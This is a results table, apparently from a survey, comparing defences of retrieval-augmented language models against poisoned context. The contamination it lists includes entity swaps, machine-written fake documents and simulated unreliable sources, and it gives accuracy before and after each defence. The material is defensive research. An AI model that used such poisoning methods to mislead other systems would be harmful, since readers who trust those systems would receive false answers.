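| Truth-Aware Context Selection | Wrong answers from a benchmark, half of the information | Llama 2-Chat 7B | 56.8 | 88.8 → – | 49.1 → 62.5 |
| ReliableRAG, judge's scores | One machine-written document | Llama 3 8B | – | 49.9 → – | 19.3 → 40.3 |
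| Weller and colleagues' extra searches | Entity swaps in 100 pages | Question-answering model | – | 100 → – | 13.8 → 33.2 |
| RA-RAG | Simulated sources, seven of nine bad | Llama 3 8B | 25.3 | – | 29.4 → 55.8 |
| MIRAGE | Machine rewrites, half of the passages | GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 → 87.6 | 53.9 → 83.4 |
| Passage Utility | None planted | Gemma2-9B | – | AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers | – |
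| CrAM, judge's scores | One machine-written report in five passages | Llama 3 8B | 55.7 | 64.3 → – | 36.8 → 62.2 |
| Credibility-aware generation | Machine-written news, three-quarters of articles | Mistral 7B | – | – | 20.4 → 61.3 |
| Choudhary and colleagues' attention filter | One machine-written passage in ten | GPT-4o | – | 69.8 → 63.0 | 55.6 → 61.4 |
| MADAM-RAG | Entity swaps, with ambiguity and noise | Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8 | – | 32.6 → 34.4 |
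| Dong and colleagues' page filter | One machine-written web page | Two search agents | – | – | Unsafe answers cut by about half |
| Corrective RAG on RAGuard | Reddit posts | Llama 2 | 50.6 | – | – → 37.2 |
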